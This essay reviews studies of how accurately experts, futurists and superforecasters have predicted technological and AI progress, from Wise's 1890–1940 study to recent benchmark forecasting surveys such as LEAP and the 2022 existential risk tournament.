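Amodei, Marcus and other well-known forecasters have each made only a few checkable forecasts, too few to judge a profession by. Researchers have therefore collected and scored forecasts from many people. The older studies graded published predictions as right or wrong. Since 2021, researchers have also asked different groups for probabilities on the same questions, which makes the comparison much fairer.

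The differences between groups have mostly been small. AI experts underestimated recent progress in AI by less than general forecasters did. But across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simply extending past trends.

### Predictions from before the computer

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

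Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. Those who expected things to stay the same were about as accurate as those who expected change.

Wise's method could have hidden some of the experts' knowledge. A hit rate does not account for how hard each prediction was, so if experts predicted specific devices while amateurs predicted vaguer trends, the experts could have known more and still scored no better. Wise also gave credit for predictions that were only partly fulfilled by 1976, which helped forecasters who were right about the direction but wrong about the date. The period he studied ended before electronic computers came into use, so the result may not hold for computing.

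### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn had trained in physics and become known as a nuclear strategist. Wiener worked with him at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities independently grade each forecast on the list. Marks ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

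The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts correct. When Albright sorted them into nine fields, about 80% were correct in computing and communications, and no more than 50% were correct in any other field. The same two people made all 100 forecasts and the same panel graded them, so the forecasters' training cannot explain the difference. Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable than other fields.

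The computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right. One of the four best-rated forecasts on the whole list was "pervasive business use of computers", and many large companies already used computers in 1967. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives, which would have required much larger changes.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found Albright's method reasonable enough that he saw little value in regrading the list. He doubted that anyone could tell whether 45% was a good result, because nobody had polled other experts in 1967 about the same innovations. Some forecasts were also too ambiguous to grade reliably. The judges disagreed widely about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", for example, but hardly at all about direct satellite broadcasts to homes.

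Kahn and Wiener were almost certainly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their main list of innovations. They followed it with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. In terms of odds, that is a probability between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%.

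A forecaster who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance, when 45 of them happened, would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In computing and communications alone, the same 90% forecasts would have scored about 0.17. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which a "great likelihood" meant something like 65% to 90%, but even at 75% the score for the whole list would be 0.34.

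### How many computers anyone would need

Several of the most quoted failed forecasts in computing are about how many machines people would buy. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of him saying it. The story may come from IBM's 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son said that the company had expected a sales trip to bring in five orders for a new computer and had received eighteen.

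Two scientists made similar remarks, although their exact words are also uncertain. Vivian Bowden, who sold computers for the British manufacturer Ferranti, wrote in 1970 that he had asked the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree about the market in about 1950. By Bowden's account, Hartree replied that three machines, at Cambridge, Manchester and Teddington, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need.

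Howard Aiken, who had a doctorate in physics, designed the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator that went into use in 1944. A former official at the US National Bureau of Standards remembered him saying that the country would never have enough work for more than one or two computers. But Aiken himself said in 1952 that people had originally thought half a dozen large computers would be enough.

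Hartree and Aiken knew as much about computers as almost anyone alive, but they were thinking of scientific calculation. According to *Reckoners*, a history of early computers, Aiken said in 1956 that it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if a machine for solving differential equations had the same basic logic as one for preparing a department store's bills. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a single family of computers for both scientific and business work. Hartree and Aiken's mistake fits Wise's finding that people predict a technology better than its effects.

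These quotations poorly represent what experts in general expected. In 2004 Steven Schnaars, who studied markets for new products, and his doctoral student Sergio Carvalho published a study of whether computer forecasts from the mid-1940s to 1964 had mostly underestimated or overestimated the market. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises their answer as pessimism in the 1940s, wild optimism in the 1950s and realism from 1958. Only experts forecasting before 1950 failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives.

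Schnaars and Carvalho concluded that the forecasts of the 1950s would have looked foolish if sales had not soared as well. Such optimistic forecasts are wrong for most products. AT&T greatly overestimated demand for its Picturephone, an early video telephone, and greatly underestimated demand for mobile phones. Schnaars and Carvalho identified their phases by reading the published record, so their study can show how the general mood changed but not which profession was most accurate.

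### Futurists and industry insiders

The programmer Dan Luu compared professional futurists with people who worked in the computer industry. He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose records he already knew. Everyone on the list did badly or was too vague to grade. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, Luu gave 10% to the trend forecaster Patrick Dixon and 3% to Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist who writes popular books about the future. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his predictions and believed this would make them more accurate than other futurists'.

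Luu then looked for people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got half his predictions right. Luu couldn't calculate a percentage for Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders because they gave too few dates, but considered their general picture of the future uncannily accurate.

He attributes Yegge's and Gates's accuracy to their deep knowledge of the field. They heard a great deal about the industry through their work, knew which parts of it mattered, and tended to learn from their mistakes. The futurists typically had one big idea, such as exponential growth, and applied it to subjects they knew only superficially.

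One of Luu's examples is Kurzweil's chart of progress in chips, which combined many measurements of silicon chips with one much older point from before silicon. The older point bent the fitted curve upwards and made growth appear to accelerate. Luu recalls that chip makers had briefly sped up because they were racing to beat the industry's roadmap, and that engineers expected this to end. Engineers also expected Dennard scaling to end soon, which was so widely known that undergraduate courses covered it.

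This makes engineers look wiser than they were. Gelsinger knew about the power problem in 2001 but still forecast a clock speed for 2010 that was far too high.

Luu acknowledges that his comparison also has a serious selection problem. He chose the insiders from memory because he thought they had good records, so their success cannot show that insiders usually forecast well. Many people with equally deep knowledge of computing made bad predictions that he had no reason to remember. Yegge's 2004 predictions also mostly covered the next five to eight years, while futurists often look decades ahead.

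The percentages also depend heavily on who grades the predictions and which ones are chosen. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 gave him a score six times as high as Luu's, although they used a different list. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Kurzweil and Yegge. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but mostly by betting against other people's unlikely predictions, which does not require knowing much about technology.

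### Professional forecasters and AI benchmarks

Forecasters are much easier to compare when they answer the same questions with probabilities. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine learning group at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Its forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

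*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that progress on two benchmarks far exceeded the forecasts. On MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on images altered to fool AI systems was slower.

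The MATH error was so large partly by chance. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, also underestimated progress, using software without this limit. In a separate forecast, for which Steinhardt paid about $2,500, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50% by 2026. A model passed 50% in 2022. The Hypermind forecasters had expected a score of 52% in 2025, and in January of that year a model from DeepSeek scored 97.3% on a sample of 500 of the problems.

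Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly high, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the MATH problems were too far beyond AI to be worth collecting. But none of these researchers had recorded a forecast, so he was comparing written probabilities with remarks in conversation.

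Steinhardt changed his view a year later, when he could compare experts' written forecasts. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks the public forecasting site Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. Both results were close to the middle of his own forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's range.

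He graded himself on only two questions, and his ranking of the tournament groups was indirect. The tournament had asked about 2024, which had not yet arrived, so he compared the groups' forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results. A group's 95th percentile is the score it gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts, the figures were 15% and 30%. By this measure both groups were overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

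Steinhardt suggests two reasons why the experts did better than he expected. Those willing to register a forecast may know more than those who are not, and people think more carefully when they have to write down a probability and could win money for getting it right. If the second reason is correct, scientists could do better in a proper forecast than their casual remarks suggest.

### The tournament of 2022

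The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the largest direct comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological risks. Participants answered up to 172 questions, and rewards encouraged them to forecast accurately and explain their reasons to people who disagreed.

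By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, including results on QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
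| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups greatly underestimated them. On the Olympiad question, the experts' figure gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gives 0.95. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, a year after the first gold-medal performances, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

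The four outcomes also provide less evidence than four independent ones would, because they largely share a cause. Language models improved faster than people expected in 2022, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to be wrong on all four.

The experts' advantage in AI could also come from a general tendency to expect fast progress. In climate technology, where progress was slow, experts did worse than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

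Across all 38 questions in the tournament, the accuracy of the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Knowledge or practice therefore helped, but the tournament did not show that either helped more than the other.

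Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was probably slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

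ForecastBench, a more recent contest, gave forecasters an even harder baseline. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and it shows forecasters the market price, which already expresses a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters, mostly AI systems, as of August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after correction for the number of tests, although the superforecasters' median was one of the two that came close. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI systems now matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Dominus's result suggests that on market questions, AI systems may be able to match them by doing little more than copying the price.

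The tournament's organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found correlations close to zero between participants' scores on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. A stronger test will be possible in 2030, when more questions will have answers. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% probability and the superforecasters 1%.

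### Four professions with similar forecasts

The tournament had too few AI experts to compare one kind with another, so the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. The AI Impacts surveys cover only published AI researchers, but LEAP's 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists, and the rest are policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

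Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress in AI. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 (5%). These results give little support to the common belief that economists doubt AI and people in the industry exaggerate it. About half of the total variation came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between forecasters, but differences between professions accounted for little of that disagreement.

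The two groups could still differ slightly. With 76 people in one and 68 in the other, the gap between their averages must be about a third of a standard deviation to be significant at the usual 5% level. The industry group was also broad, with only 20 of its 76 members working for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff at the leading AI companies could therefore differ from everyone else without the results showing it. The heads of those companies expected much faster progress than the median expert did.

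Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers, with no significant difference on 69% of questions. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But the superforecasters expected more from AI in medicine, predicting that drugs discovered with AI would earn 45% of the sales revenue from recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' prediction of 25%.

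LEAP gave its panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of their fellow panellists would choose each one in 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, a widely quoted figure that the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The answer doesn't measure that chance, because someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. The institute corrected its description after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out.

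*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about what AI would do to the American economy. The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. But they expected even rapid progress to raise growth only to 3.5%, because companies take time to adopt new technology and regulation or a lack of infrastructure can slow them further.

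Disagreement within each group was again much larger than between groups. Karger and colleagues also separated disagreement about how capable AI will be from disagreement about its effects on the economy. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from expecting different economic effects from equally capable AI.

No one can tell yet which group is right, because the earliest forecasts are for 2030. Even then, a single year's growth will be weak evidence. American economic growth often changes by one or two percentage points from one year to the next, more than the half-point difference between 2.5% and 2.0%.

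### Questions resolved since 2025

Professions that agreed with each other could still all be wrong. In late 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

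That result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 hard problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models combined. The forecast was still much too low, since the experts had expected the best single model to need five years to reach this score.

The panel's forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, also seems to have come true years early. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by the end of 2030. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the much harder fourth tier.

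LEAP members also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, this happened about a year after they answered. The quarter of the experts who gave less than 30% would then score badly, although the result would not make the 60% forecast wrong.

In a LEAP survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1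 hours. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Superforecasters no longer always expect less progress than experts. In the same survey, their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since 2025 they had also revised their expectations of how much AI would change society by more than the experts had, since their forecasts in 2022 had been more cautious.

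Another group forecast benchmark results much more accurately, over a shorter period. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers for forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

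| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
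| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters had an easier task than those in the tournament. They predicted only about a year ahead, and some had seen new results from OpenAI's o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. They also volunteered because they were interested in AI, so they do not represent AI professionals in general.

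As in Wise's study, the forecasters were less accurate about the effects of the technology. They underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the growth rates they typically assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons to "high", which it did. They gave probabilities of 60% and 65% that its ratings for computer security and for models acting on their own would rise, and both did. The three risk-rating forecasts together have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

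Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of benchmark results could not show whose long-range date was more likely to be right.
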